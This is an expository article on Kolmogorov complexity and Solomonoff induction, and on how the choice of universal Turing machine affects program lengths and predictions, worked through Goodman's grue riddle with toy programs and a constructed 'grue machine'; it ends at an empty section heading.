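# Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of a universal Turing machine

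## Measuring simplicity by the length of a program

Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple or complicated an object is by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The object can be, for example, a text, a picture or a series of measurements. An object with a regular pattern has a short program and so low complexity, while an object without any pattern has no program much shorter than itself. The measure is the central concept of algorithmic information theory, a field between mathematics and computer science that Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s. Researchers use it mainly to study randomness and in the theory of induction, where it makes precise the old advice to prefer the simpler hypothesis.

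The length of a program depends on the programming language. A theorem limits this dependence but does not remove it, and mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much the remaining dependence matters.

### The trouble with informal simplicity

Occam's razor is the maxim that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is preferable, but it doesn't specify what makes one explanation simpler than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, the number of kinds of thing the theory assumes to exist. Both counts depend on the vocabulary used. Joining two laws with an "and" turns them into one principle, and whether whales and herring are one kind of thing or two depends on the words available. *On the role of simplicity in science* (Scorzato, 2013) states more generally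 that the notions of simplicity that can be precisely defined depend strongly on the language of the theory.

Word count is also a poor measure of simplicity. The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein replied to Occam's razor that the simplest explanation is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam’s Razor* explains that this sentence is short because speaker and listener already share the word "witch" and many assumptions about what witches are and can do. Abbreviating the whole sentence to a single nonsense word would not make the claim simpler, since someone would first have to explain the word. The same effect makes Thor look like a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, because people have a built-in vocabulary for anger but not for calculus. Yet a program that simulates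 the equations would be far easier to write than one that simulates a god with emotions, which would have to reproduce something like a human mind.

Blaming a witch for the sequence 0101010101 also makes the report longer, because the report must still spell out which sequence the witch made.

Program length helps measure simplicity because a computer has no background knowledge, so the programmer must write out whatever the explanation needs. But a programming language has built-in commands, and these can hide complexity just as the word "witch" does.

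### Strings, machines and the definition

A binary string is a finite sequence of zeros and ones, and |x| is the length of the string x. Binary strings can encode any text, image or table of data, so a theory of strings applies to all of them.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. Given an input string p, it either halts with an output string or runs for ever. The machine is like an interpreter for a programming language, and p is like a program in that language. The notation U(p) = x means that machine U halts on program p with output x.

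A universal machine can imitate every other machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) restates Solomonoff's 1964 definition, in which a machine U is universal if for every machine V there is a string v such that U(vp) = V(p) for all programs p, where either both machines halt with the same output or neither halts. Solomonoff called v the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other, and it is also called the compiler prefix. It lets U run any program for V, like an interpreter for one programming language written in another.

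The Kolmogorov complexity of x on the machine U is then

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

the length of the shortest program that makes U output x. The subscript is part of the definition. U is the reference machine, the universal machine on which one has decided to measure program lengths.

Kolmogorov required only that the machine be optimal, meaning that its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Every universal machine is optimal, but an optimal machine need not be universal. It might, for example, halt only on programs of even length. For plain complexity the difference does not matter, because Bauwens and his co-authors prove that every complexity function that comes from an optimal machine also comes from a universal one.

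### A million ones, a million digits, a million tosses

Three strings each have a million bits. The first is all ones, the second is the first million binary digits of π, and the third records a million tosses of a fair coin.

In Python, `print('1'*10**6)` produces the ones with 16 characters, or 128 bits at eight bits a character. A program for the digits of π can use one of the known series that converge to the number, which takes two or three hundred characters, or very roughly 2,000 bits. For the coin tosses, the shortest method is normally to store the record and print it, which takes a million bits plus a short printing instruction. These figures are upper limits for Python. A shorter program might exist, and the figures would differ in another language.

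The digits of π look like coin tosses. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (Landsman, 2026) prints fifty decimal digits that come after the first million of π, and without the caption no reader would guess their origin. Counting digits does not reveal it either, because each digit seems to turn up a tenth of the time, each pair a hundredth of the time, and so on. Nobody has proved this, but it has held up over billions of decimals. Program length does reveal the difference, since the program for π is about 500 times shorter than the one for the coin tosses.

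Strings with short programs are rare. There are 2^j strings of length j, so at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1 programs are shorter than m bits. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than 2^m strings have a complexity below m. Compressing a string of length n by more than k bits requires a program shorter than n − k bits, and fewer than 2^(n−k) strings have one. Since there are 2^n strings of length n, fewer than one in 2^k of them can be compressed by more than k bits. Fewer than one in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty. The record of the coin tosses therefore almost certainly has no program shorter than 999,980 bits.

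This count holds for every machine. A machine's designer can choose which strings get short programs, but cannot increase the number of short programs.

Bauwens and colleagues apply the idea to a puzzle about evidence. A thousand tails in a row would convince anyone that a coin is not fair, while an ordinary mixed run would not, even though a fair coin produces each particular sequence with the same probability, 2^-1000. Classical probability theory does not explain the difference. The explanation based on complexity is that a thousand tails is an improbable outcome with a short description, and few outcomes have short descriptions. An outcome of n tosses whose complexity is n − d counts against the fair coin about as heavily as a statistical test with a p-value of 2^-d (the p-value is the chance of so extreme a result from a fair coin). Because the complexity appears in an exponent, a disagreement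 of thirty bits between two reference machines changes the strength of the evidence by a factor of about a billion.

### The invariance theorem

How far can two reference machines disagree? The invariance theorem gives a limit. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof takes a few lines. Let q be the compiler prefix that makes U behave like V, and let p be a shortest program for x on V. Then U(qp) = V(p) = x, so qp is a program for x on U, and its length is |q| + K_V(x). The shortest program on U cannot be longer than that:

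K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |q|.

V is also universal, so there is a compiler prefix r for the opposite direction, and K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |r|. The theorem follows with c equal to the larger of |q| and |r|. Neither prefix depends on x, so c is the same for a string of ten bits as for a string of ten billion.

The theorem fixes the two machines first, which fixes c, and the bound then holds for all strings. If someone instead picks a string first, the theorem doesn't prevent its complexity from depending heavily on the machine, because one can build a machine to suit that string. Let s be the record of the million coin tosses. Define a machine V that outputs s when its program is the single bit 1, and that runs U on the rest of the program whenever the program begins with 0. V is universal, since it can do everything U can do with programs one bit longer, but the complexity of s on V is one bit. The theorem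 still holds. Its proof shows that K_U(s) is at most |q| + 1, where q is the compiler prefix that lets U run programs written for V, so q must be nearly a million bits long and in effect contain s.

Which of two strings is simpler can also depend on the machine. If x is simpler than y on U by more than 2c bits, it is simpler on every machine within c bits of U. Below that margin the order may reverse. Even the parity of the complexity can vary, since some universal machines give every string an even complexity and others give every string an odd one. Most theorems in the field avoid the problem because they are stated only up to an additive constant, and Bauwens and colleagues discuss the exceptions.

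For infinite sequences, the dependence on the choice of machine can disappear. Landsman defines an infinite sequence as random if there is some constant c such that, for every N, its first N bits have complexity at least N − c. Changing the machine changes the value of c, but such a constant still exists. Nobody has a comparable way to remove the dependence for finite strings, and all actual data are finite, so Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the predicate "grue" also applies to program lengths.

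### Programs that mark their own end, and why nobody can compute K

So far any string could be a program. Complexity in this sense is called plain complexity, and its defect is that the machine is told where the program ends, as though a third symbol besides 0 and 1 marked the place. Prefix-free programs fix this. In a prefix-free set no program is the beginning of another, so a machine that reads bit by bit can stop at the right place without an end marker. Leonid Levin introduced this version, and Chaitin later found it independently. It makes programs only slightly longer. An arbitrary string x can be encoded in such a program as the length of x in binary with every digit doubled, then 01 to mark the end of the length, then x itself. This gives the bound K_U(x) ≤ |x| + 2 log₂|x| + c, which Landsman also derives. For a string of a million bits, the encoding adds 42 bits. Using prefix-free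 programs also ensures that the numbers 2^-|p| for all the programs p on which the machine halts add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. From here on K_U refers to prefix-free programs. The invariance theorem and the count of compressible strings hold for it by the same arguments.

No program can compute K_U. The proof adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer that nobody can describe in fewer than eighteen words", a phrase that itself describes the integer in thirteen words. Suppose a program of, say, 10,000 bits returned K_U(x) for any string x. A slightly larger program could use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one with a complexity above one million. The search loop might add 1,000 bits, and the number one million a few dozen more. The larger program would then have little over 11,000 bits, but it would print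 a string that has no program shorter than a million bits. That is a contradiction, so the supposed program cannot exist.

We can approximate K_U(x) from above by running all possible programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and recording the shortest one that has halted with output x. The length of the recorded program eventually reaches K_U(x), but in general we cannot tell when, because a shorter program that is still running might yet halt with output x, and determining whether it will is Turing's halting problem. Lower bounds are even harder to establish. Any consistent mathematical theory strong enough for ordinary mathematics has some constant C such that the theory cannot prove K_U(x) > C for any string x, although the inequality holds for infinitely many strings. Even when we are practically certain that a long record of coin tosses is incompressible, we have no hope of proving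 it.

A change of machine does not help. By the same proof, every function that stays within a constant of K_U is uncomputable too.

### From lengths to probabilities

A program length becomes a probability if one lets chance write the program. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe the experiment in its modern form. Take a universal machine U that asks for another bit of input whenever it needs one and emits its output symbol by symbol. Supply the input by tossing a fair coin. The universal prior M_U(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. As a formula,

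M_U(x) = Σ 2^-|p|,

where the sum runs over every string p that makes the output begin with x, so long as no shorter beginning of p already does so.

Suppose a program of L bits outputs x. The first L tosses spell out that program with probability 2^-L, and whenever they do, the machine outputs x. Other programs for x can only add to the total probability M_U(x), so M_U(x) ≥ 2^-L. Applying this to the shortest program gives M_U(x) ≥ 2^-K_U(x). On a machine that ran Python, the string of a million ones would have a probability of at least 2^-128, while a typical record of a million tosses would have a probability of about 2^-1,000,000.

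The sum includes long programs as well as short ones, which fits the idea that we should not discard an explanation merely because a shorter one exists. In practice, the shortest program accounts for most of the result. If the shortest program that makes the output begin with x has 1,000 bits, then the probability of x lies between about 2^-1000 and 2^-980, by an inequality in Gács and Vitányi's account.

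Solomonoff induction predicts with this prior by conditioning on the data so far. After the observations x, the probability that y comes next is M_U(xy) / M_U(x). Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so the hypothesis must fit the data twice as well to compensate. *Occam's Razor* illustrates why this rate is right with six coin tosses that come up HTTHHT. The hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to show exactly this sequence fits the data 64 times better than the hypothesis of a fair coin, which gives the sequence a probability of 1/64. But a program for the fixed coin has to store the six outcomes, and the six extra bits divide its prior probability by 64. The two factors cancel, so the fixed coin gains no advantage. Without this penalty, any sequence of tosses would suggest that the coin was fixed. But if forty tosses strictly alternate, and a program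 for alternation is fifteen bits longer than the program for a fair coin, the alternation hypothesis loses a factor of 2^15 in prior probability, gains 2^40 in fit, and comes out ahead by 2^25.

The universal prior depends on the reference machine just as K_U does. With probability 2^-|q| the first tosses happen to spell out the compiler prefix q from U to V, and from then on U treats the remaining tosses as V would have. So

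M_U(x) ≥ 2^-|q| · M_V(x) for every x.

A difference of a constant number of bits in program length becomes a constant factor in probability. The known limits on how many errors Solomonoff induction can make also follow from this inequality.

Like K_U, the universal prior is uncomputable, though it can be approximated from below. It is also not quite a probability distribution, because on some inputs the machine prints x and then runs forever without printing another symbol, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. Levin accepted this, but Solomonoff wanted to rescale the probabilities and argued about it with Levin and Robert Solovay for years.

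### Who found what

Solomonoff was the first to measure simplicity by program length, which he did while working on the problem of induction. At the Dartmouth summer conference of 1956, he asked how to predict the continuation of a sequence from its beginning. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, wondered whether a machine that had produced the beginning would give a reasonable continuation if it kept running. The participants took the idea no further. In a technical report of November 1960, Solomonoff proposed to give a sequence the probability 2^-n if its shortest binary description has n digits, where a description is a program for a general-purpose computer. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, developed the proposal into several models of prediction and discussed how far they depend on the exact Turing machine. He used complexity only as an auxiliary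 quantity, but he proved the invariance theorem. Gács and Vitányi judge that, of all the objections he addressed in the 1960 report, he dealt most successfully with the dependence on the machine.

Kolmogorov was interested in information and randomness. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of his 1965 Russian paper, Kolmogorov (1968) presented an algorithmic approach alongside the two existing ones. The combinatorial approach measures information by the number of possible values of a variable, and the probabilistic approach by their probabilities. Kolmogorov's definition applies to a single object and needs no set of alternatives. He reached his conclusions in 1963 and 1964 without knowing of Solomonoff's work, which few people had noticed. He credited Solomonoff in print after learning of it, but the measure still came to be named after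 Kolmogorov.

Chaitin was the third person to invent Kolmogorov complexity. His 1966 paper dealt with the size of a particular kind of Turing machine and did not contain the general notion. In his 1969 paper, he constructed a specific machine and observed that its program lengths exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant, which is again the invariance theorem.

All three thus knew that the measure depends on the machine and that this dependence has a limit. Solomonoff and Chaitin don't say in these papers which machine is the right one. Kolmogorov did comment on the choice in 1965, in a passage that Bauwens and colleagues quote. He doubted that anyone could choose a machine without being arbitrary, but expected the reasonable candidates to differ little enough for practical purposes.

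## Green, grue and the language of programs

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman published his puzzle about grue in the book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* in 1955. He wrote about words for colours, but the puzzle applies almost unchanged to programs.

### Goodman's emeralds

Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and found every one green. Most of us would conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman picked a future time t and defined two new colour words. A thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Bleen has the same definition with green and blue swapped. All emeralds could be grue without any stone changing colour, because the ones dug up after t would have been blue all along.

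Every green emerald examined before t is also grue. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) compares two arguments. One has a thousand premises, from "Emerald 1 is green" to "Emerald 1000 is green", and concludes that all emeralds are green. The other replaces "green" with "grue" throughout. All the premises are true and the two arguments have the same form, but their conclusions contradict each other about every emerald not examined before t. If their form made them good arguments, the same thousand emeralds would be good evidence both that the later ones are green and that they are blue, which is absurd.

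In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. Goodman put that question aside because he thought that rules of inference, in logic as much as in induction, need no justification beyond their agreement with the inferences people accept. He wanted to know which rules of induction people follow. Grue is a counterexample to the obvious candidate, that every generalisation gains support from its instances. Goodman called the resulting problem the new riddle of induction.

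People already knew before 1955 that a pattern can continue in many ways. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points to William Stanley Jevons, who in 1874 gave examples of number patterns that hold for a while and then break down. According to Norton, what was new in 1955 was the argument that no account of induction can choose between the continuations, which depends on a symmetry between the two pairs of words.

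### The objection that grue mentions a time

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts from. If we start from "green" and "blue", we have to mention a time t to define "grue", which is why most people's first reaction is that "grue" is a trick word. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention t to define "green": a thing is green if people examine it before t and it is grue, or if they do not examine it before t and it is bleen.

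| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

Speaks shows that a ban on such words would be either too weak or too strong. A ban on words that contain a reference to a time would not exclude "grue", which is a single word like "green". A ban on words that someone could define by referring to a time would exclude every word in the language.

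Counting words does not help either. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) describes a language with the words "grue" and "bleen" but no words for green and blue. Its speakers can say "All emeralds are grue" in four words, but to say that all emeralds are green, they need "All emeralds are grue before January 1, 2030, and then bleen afterwards". If they and English speakers both prefer the shorter sentence, the two groups will make opposite predictions.

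Norton explains why, as long as the symmetry holds, we cannot object to grue on the grounds that two green emeralds look the same whenever people examine them, while a grue emerald from before t looks different from one from after t. If we exchange "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen", Goodman's definitions of the new words become definitions of the old ones. Any relation of "same colour" that we define from green and blue therefore has a counterpart that the other speakers define from grue and bleen, and by their standard a green emerald from before t does not match one from after t.

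The trick also works for whole theories. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that a scientist can introduce a new symbol Ξ and write all the laws of a theory as the single equation Ξ = 0. So every strange theory that fits the data looks simple in some language. To avoid this, Scorzato requires that the basic quantities of a theory be directly measurable. Goodman preferred words with a good record in past predictions, which he called entrenched.

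### Emeralds as a string of bits

A switch of colour seems to require extra code in a program. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue among the problems that Solomonoff's theory is supposed to overcome, but for which the arguments still need to be worked out in more detail.

We record emeralds in the order in which people examine them, writing 1 for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one. We use a position N in this record instead of the time t. We can then state both hypotheses without colour words: the green hypothesis is that the record consists of ones for ever, and the grue hypothesis is that it consists of N ones followed by zeros for ever.

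In Python, the green hypothesis needs only one line:

```
while True: print(1)
```

With N equal to one million, the grue hypothesis might look like this:

```
n=0
while True: n+=1; print(int(n<=10**6))
```

The green program has 20 characters and the grue program has 42, counting the line break. Shorter programs may exist, but the grue program has to count the emeralds, compare the count with N and contain some description of N, and the green program does none of this. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses a similar pair of toy programs, one for endless zeros and one for ten zeros followed by ones.

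On an ordinary machine U, then, the grue program is longer than the green one by about K_U(N) bits for the number N, plus a fixed number of bits for the counting and switching. Python encodes programs inefficiently, and its 22 extra characters take up 176 bits. On a machine with a more compact encoding, most of the extra length would come from N itself, and it takes about 20 bits to single out one number from a million. If the grue program is 20 bits longer in total, the prior odds in favour of green are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one.

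The first N emeralds do not change these odds, because both hypotheses predict a one at each of these positions with certainty. Someone who has seen N green emeralds and compares only these two hypotheses should still think the next emerald is a million times more likely to be green than not.

There are many other grue hypotheses, however, one for each possible position of the switch, and a predictor has to take all of them into account. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, gives the total. After n ones and nothing else, the universal prior gives the next bit a probability of being zero of

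M_U(0 | 1^n) = 2^(−K_U(n) + O(1)).

Here 1^n means a string of n ones, and O(1) stands for an error that stays below some fixed number of bits. For most n the result is of the order of 1/n, so the chance that the next emerald is blue is very roughly one in a thousand after a thousand green ones, and one in a million after a million. The chance is noticeably higher when n has a short description. For example, Python can write 10^18 in six characters, while a typical number of that size takes about nineteen digits. A Solomonoff predictor would therefore give a slightly higher probability to a switch after exactly 10^18 emeralds than after most numbers nearby, because it gives simple switching points more weight than complicated ones.

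### Müller's two tests

The physicist Müller encounters the grue problem in a theory where the universal prior gives the probability of what an observer sees next. He proves that regularities tend to persist. A regularity here is a computable yes-or-no test of the record so far. The test must be sustainable, meaning that after a yes, another yes is always possible at the next step. After n yeses in a row, the probability that the next result is no goes to zero as n grows, fast enough that the sum of these probabilities over all n is finite.

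This theorem applies to grue just as well as to green. Let f test whether the last bit of the record is one. Let f′ give the same result as f for records of up to N bits and the opposite result for longer ones. A record of N ones passes both tests at every step, but the next bit must be one for the record to pass f again and zero for it to pass f′.

Müller's solution is that the theorem describes only the long run. For the test f, the sum of the probabilities of a "no" answer is at most about K(f), the complexity of f in bits. The bound for f′ is higher because a program for f′ must also contain N. He therefore expects f to become stable much sooner than f′, which would become stable only well after N, and only if the observer had seen the bits switch.

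The two limits do not settle the matter by themselves. Both are several bits, and a probability is never more than one, so each limit allows an almost certain failure at step N + 1. Green is favoured because f is the simpler test on U. Earlier in the paper, Müller says that there is no correct universal machine, connects this with Goodman's riddle, and accepts as predictions of his theory only statements that hold for every universal machine. His theory does not predict the colour of emerald N + 1, because one can build a universal machine on which blue is the likely colour.

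### The grue machine

Suppose a version of Python differs from the usual one only in its `print` command, which counts the bits it prints and swaps 0 and 1 after the millionth. In this language, the one-line program `while True: print(1)` prints a million ones and then zeros forever. The longer program, which counts to a million and then switches from `print(1)` to `print(0)`, prints ones forever because the two switches cancel out.

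The same change is possible for any reference machine. Let φ be the operation that leaves the first N bits of a string as they are and flips all later bits. Doing this twice restores the original string, so φ(φ(x)) = x. The grue machine V runs U and applies φ to the output:

V(p) = φ(U(p)).

V is a universal machine. To see this, take any machine T, and let T′ be the machine that runs T and flips its output after position N, so that T′(p) = φ(T(p)). Because U is universal, there is some prefix w that makes U behave like T′. If we run the same prefix on V, we get

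V(wp) = φ(U(wp)) = φ(T′(p)) = φ(φ(T(p))) = T(p).

So V can imitate any machine, since T was arbitrary. Müller proves this for every reversible, computable recoding that preserves prefixes (if one string begins another, it still does after both are recoded). His example is flipping all the bits, but flipping only the bits after N also meets his conditions.

It follows directly from the definition of V that a program prints x on V exactly when it prints φ(x) on U. Hence

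K_V(x) = K_U(φ(x)) for every x.

The operation φ turns the green sequence into the grue sequence and vice versa. A machine that applies φ to U's output therefore swaps their program lengths exactly, without the additive constant that appears in most results in this field. If the green program has 30 bits on U and the switch adds 20 bits, the grue program has 50 bits on U. On the other machine, the green program has 50 bits and the grue program has 30.

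| Sequence | Shortest program on U | Shortest program on V |
|---|---|---|
| Ones for ever | 30 bits | 50 bits |
| N ones, then zeros for ever | 50 bits | 30 bits |

On V the prior odds are a million to one in favour of grue.

The same substitution works for the universal prior, so M_V(x) = M_U(φ(x)). If x has at most N bits, φ does not change it, and the two priors give it the same probability. A person who predicts with U and a person who predicts with V therefore make the same predictions up to position N, whatever the data, and no experiment in that period can give either of them a reason to switch machines. If the first N emeralds were all green, the U user then thinks there is about one chance in a million that the next one is blue, while the V user gives about the same odds that it is green.

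One might still hope to show that V is the more complicated machine, since its description on U needs the extra instruction about flipping bits. Let q be the compiler prefix that makes U behave like V, so that U(qp) = V(p). It contains N and the instruction to flip, which cost about 20 bits together. Now run the same prefix on V:

V(qp) = φ(U(qp)) = φ(V(p)) = φ(φ(U(p))) = U(p).

So q also makes V behave like U, which means the translations in the two directions are the same string, not just strings of the same length. Someone who starts with either machine will describe the other as their own machine with a flip after N. Goodman's predicates are symmetric in the same way, with definitions in place of the compiler prefix.

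This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which allows the order of two strings to reverse when their complexities differ by less than twice the length of the translation program. Here the difference and the program's length are both about 20 bits.

Grue is only one example of how the choice of machine can change a prediction. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), for any short string of data and any finite continuation of it, there is a universal machine on which the universal prior predicts that continuation. Neth calls machines like V "gruesome" and concludes that, unless there is a principled reason to prefer a natural machine to a gruesome one, Solomonoff prediction gives us no reason to expect another zero after a long run of zeros.

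### Raw observations instead of labels

A common reply is that programs should predict what instruments measure, not what people call it. Green and blue light have different wavelengths, and a spectrometer gives the same reading for the same wavelength on any date. If the hypotheses are programs that output wavelengths, it seems that any change from green to blue must appear in the output, even if the word "grue" covers both.

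This deals with one version of the puzzle, in which a person records the emeralds by writing 1 for grue and 0 for bleen, so that the simple sequence of ones means that all emeralds are grue. Neth mentions this freedom in how we turn the world into bits as a separate worry. If everyone agrees to record the spectrometer's readings, that freedom is gone.

But the grue machine never relabelled anything. The U user and the V user have the same record, with a 1 for each green stone, and they disagree about which bit comes next. They would still disagree if the record gave wavelengths. Suppose each reading is in nanometres, about 530 for green and about 470 for blue. Define a machine that runs U and, from reading N + 1 onwards, swaps 530 and 470. Swapping twice restores the original readings, so the same proof as before shows that the machine is universal. The short program that makes U output 530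 for ever makes this machine output N green readings followed by blue ones.

Müller's result about recodings shows that changing the code for the data has the same effect on the prior as changing the machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* discusses whether it would be easier to agree on a natural way to encode data than on a natural machine, and concludes that the two tasks are equivalent, so the core of the problem remains. Fixing the encoding therefore still leaves the machine to be chosen.

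### One hypothesis and an arbitrary hypothesis

Aaronson, a computer scientist, thinks that the choice between green and grue as basic words matters less and less as learning problems become more complicated. He considers a learner who sees examples and looks for a rule that sorts data points into two classes. Each data point takes n bits to describe. For a language L in which one can write down such rules, he distinguishes two quantities:

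- κ_L(h) is the length of the shortest description of one particular hypothesis h.
- κ_L(n) is the number of bits that one needs for an arbitrary hypothesis about n-bit data points, that is, the largest value of κ_L(h) among them.

If L has "grue" and "bleen" but not "green" and "blue", descriptions become longer. If one has to spell out "grue before January 1, 2030, and then bleen afterwards" every time, κ_L(n) might grow by a factor of about ten. If L allows definitions, one can define green and blue once and refer back to them, which adds only a constant. In both cases, κ_L(n) grows with n in almost the same way. A change of vocabulary does not turn polynomial growth into exponential growth, the difference that computer scientists usually care about. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect".

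The argument is correct, but it answers a different question from Goodman's. The prediction for emerald N + 1 depends on the lengths of two particular hypotheses. The constant that drops out of Aaronson's comparison is the whole difference between those lengths, 20 bits in our example, and it determines which hypothesis is favored at odds of a million to one. The name "small-n effect" can mislead, because n measures how complicated a single data point is, not how many emeralds have been examined. Examining more emeralds before position N does not make the effect smaller.

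Aaronson's model also assumes that the learner's later test cases come from the same source as the examples, which he regards as its most serious drawback. This assumption excludes cases like Goodman's puzzle, where all the examples come from before t and the question is about what comes after t.

Aaronson grants that the choice between green and grue could matter for predicting the colour of future emeralds, and says that complexity theory does not solve the riddle. He compares grue to a programming language that has no multiplication but has a built-in function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A normal programmer would switch to another language, or define multiplication in terms of F once and then forget about F. He thinks there is a genuine problem of why multiplication and green go with "the grain of the world" while F and grue go against it, but that it has more to do with the world than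 with human concepts. If he is right, we should not expect a purely formal measure of length to explain the difference.

### When symmetry removes the difference

Norton, a philosopher of science, uses Goodman's own symmetry against him. He argues that the riddle does no damage whether or not the two descriptions of the world are perfectly symmetric.

Suppose that they are. Physicists know many pairs of descriptions that are symmetric in this way, and they usually take them to describe the same facts. One of Norton's examples is a universe in which all lengths and durations double overnight while all masses halve. If we leave gravity out, every law of physics and every measured number stays the same, since the rulers and clocks change along with everything else. The light from an emerald would drop from 550 terahertz, which is green, to 275 terahertz, which is infrared, but no instrument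 would register the change. So "emeralds stay green" and "emeralds turn from green to infrared" describe the same world. Norton argues that a complete science in the language of green and a complete science in the language of grue would also describe the same facts, so no account of induction should choose between them.

To get a perfect symmetry without rewriting all of science, Norton has to invent a very artificial case. He imagines emeralds shaped like left and right hands, and a word "reft-handed" that means right-handed before time t and left-handed afterwards. In an ordinary world, we could carry a right-handed glove from an old emerald to a new one and see whether it still fits, so "right-handed" and "reft-handed" would lead to different predictions. To remove this difference, Norton has to put each emerald in a separate space, with no way to compare hands between spaces.

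In ordinary circumstances the descriptions are not symmetric, because other facts favour green. Gems of the same type generally have the same physical properties, including colour, but grue-like properties are not constant in this way. A person can also see that a stone is green without knowing the date. An account of induction may use such facts. Norton admits that we know them only through earlier inductions in gemology and chemistry, which raises the old problem of how induction works at all, but he thinks grue adds nothing new to that problem.

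U and V are perfectly symmetric to each other, but the green and grue sequences are different strings, not two descriptions of the same facts. They differ at bit N + 1. In Norton's expanding universe every reading stays the same, whereas here the U user and the V user predict different readings on the same instrument, and one of them will be wrong. An account of induction therefore has a real difference to get right, despite the symmetry of the machines.

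Adding other facts to the record does not favour green over grue, even if someone puts the whole of gemology and chemistry at the start, before the emeralds. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends adding prior knowledge in this way when the data are short. However, one can build a grue machine V for the longer record as well, with an N that lies beyond the end of everything known so far. V gives exactly the same probability as U to every possible record of that length. Evidence that gems of one type share a colour therefore supports neither machine over the other, and after N the V user will expect the opposite of what that evidence suggests to the U user. Facts about gems can favour green only if we use them to choose the machine. Norton's solution is not available within Solomonoff induction, which uses facts as data for a machine that somebody has already chosen.

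### What a fixed machine settles

Still, once people agree on U, every hypothesis has a fixed program length, so nobody can shorten a hypothesis by inventing a word for it, as they could with Goodman's words. People can also check a claim that a 50-bit program prints N ones and then zeros by counting its bits and studying what it does. They cannot in general prove that no shorter program exists, because K_U is uncomputable, but they can compare the shortest programs found so far.

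A fixed machine also has to be used for every question. With words, one could call emeralds grue and grass green, or choose a new t whenever the old one had passed without a change. Müller insists that whoever picks a universal machine must keep it when new data arrive. This rule makes the grue machine much less flexible than the word "grue", because the machine shortens the description of only one switching point. Suppose that V flips U's output bits after position N, and that we want to describe emeralds that turn blue after some other position N′. Printing that sequence on V requires a program that would make U switch twice, at N and at N′. If N and N′ are unrelated and each takes about 20 bits to specify, this program is about 40 bits longer than V's program for grue with a switch at N, and about 20 bits longer than its program for green. A person who uses V therefore treats every switching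 point except N much as we do.

The disagreement can also be measured in bits. The two users differ by one compiler prefix of about 20 bits, and a machine that favoured a more elaborate change of colour would need a longer prefix. Goodman's version had no such measure, only the fact that each side could define the other's words.

We still have no reason to start with U. Ranking the two machines by program length would not give us one, because we would have to choose a third machine too, on which to measure them.

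## The view that the choice of machine hardly matters

Most people who work in algorithmic information theory pick a universal machine, call it U and do not defend the choice. They know that another machine would give different numbers, but expect the difference to stop mattering once there are enough data. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, credits Solomonoff with a "unique" choice of prior, although there are infinitely many universal machines and each has its own prior. Calling the choice unique only makes sense if the differences between these priors are negligible. The argument that they are negligible starts from an inequality called dominance.

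### Dominance

Suppose the data come from a computable source, meaning a random process whose probabilities a program can calculate, and let μ(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. Examples include a fair coin, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and a program that prints the digits of π. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, every physical system we know of is computable, so the assumption is weak.

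For every computable source there is a machine that turns fair coin tosses into samples from it. For the 70 per cent coin, the machine reads its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. It prints 1 if the number is below 0.7 and 0 otherwise. It then takes the piece of the interval containing the number, divides that piece in the same proportion, prints the next bit by the same rule, and so on. A random number falls into the piece for the string x with probability μ(x).

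Because U is universal, some prefix makes it behave like this machine. Let K_U(μ), the complexity of the source, be the length of the shortest such prefix. If we feed U with coin tosses, the first tosses spell out this prefix with probability 2^-K_U(μ), and from then on the output follows μ. So

M_U(x) ≥ 2^-K_U(μ) · μ(x) for every x.

This property is called dominance, and the argument for it is the same as for the earlier inequality between two universal priors. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, define the prior slightly differently, as a weighted sum over all sources in which μ has the weight 2^-K_U(μ). Dominance follows immediately from their definition, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

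A machine that can print every string may still lack this property. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the example of a machine that copies its input to its output. It produces n zeros with probability 2^-n, while a source that prints only zeros produces them with probability 1, so no constant bounds the ratio between the two probabilities for all n. Even after a million zeros, someone predicting with the copying machine would think the next bit was equally likely to be a zero or a one.

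### From dominance to limits on error

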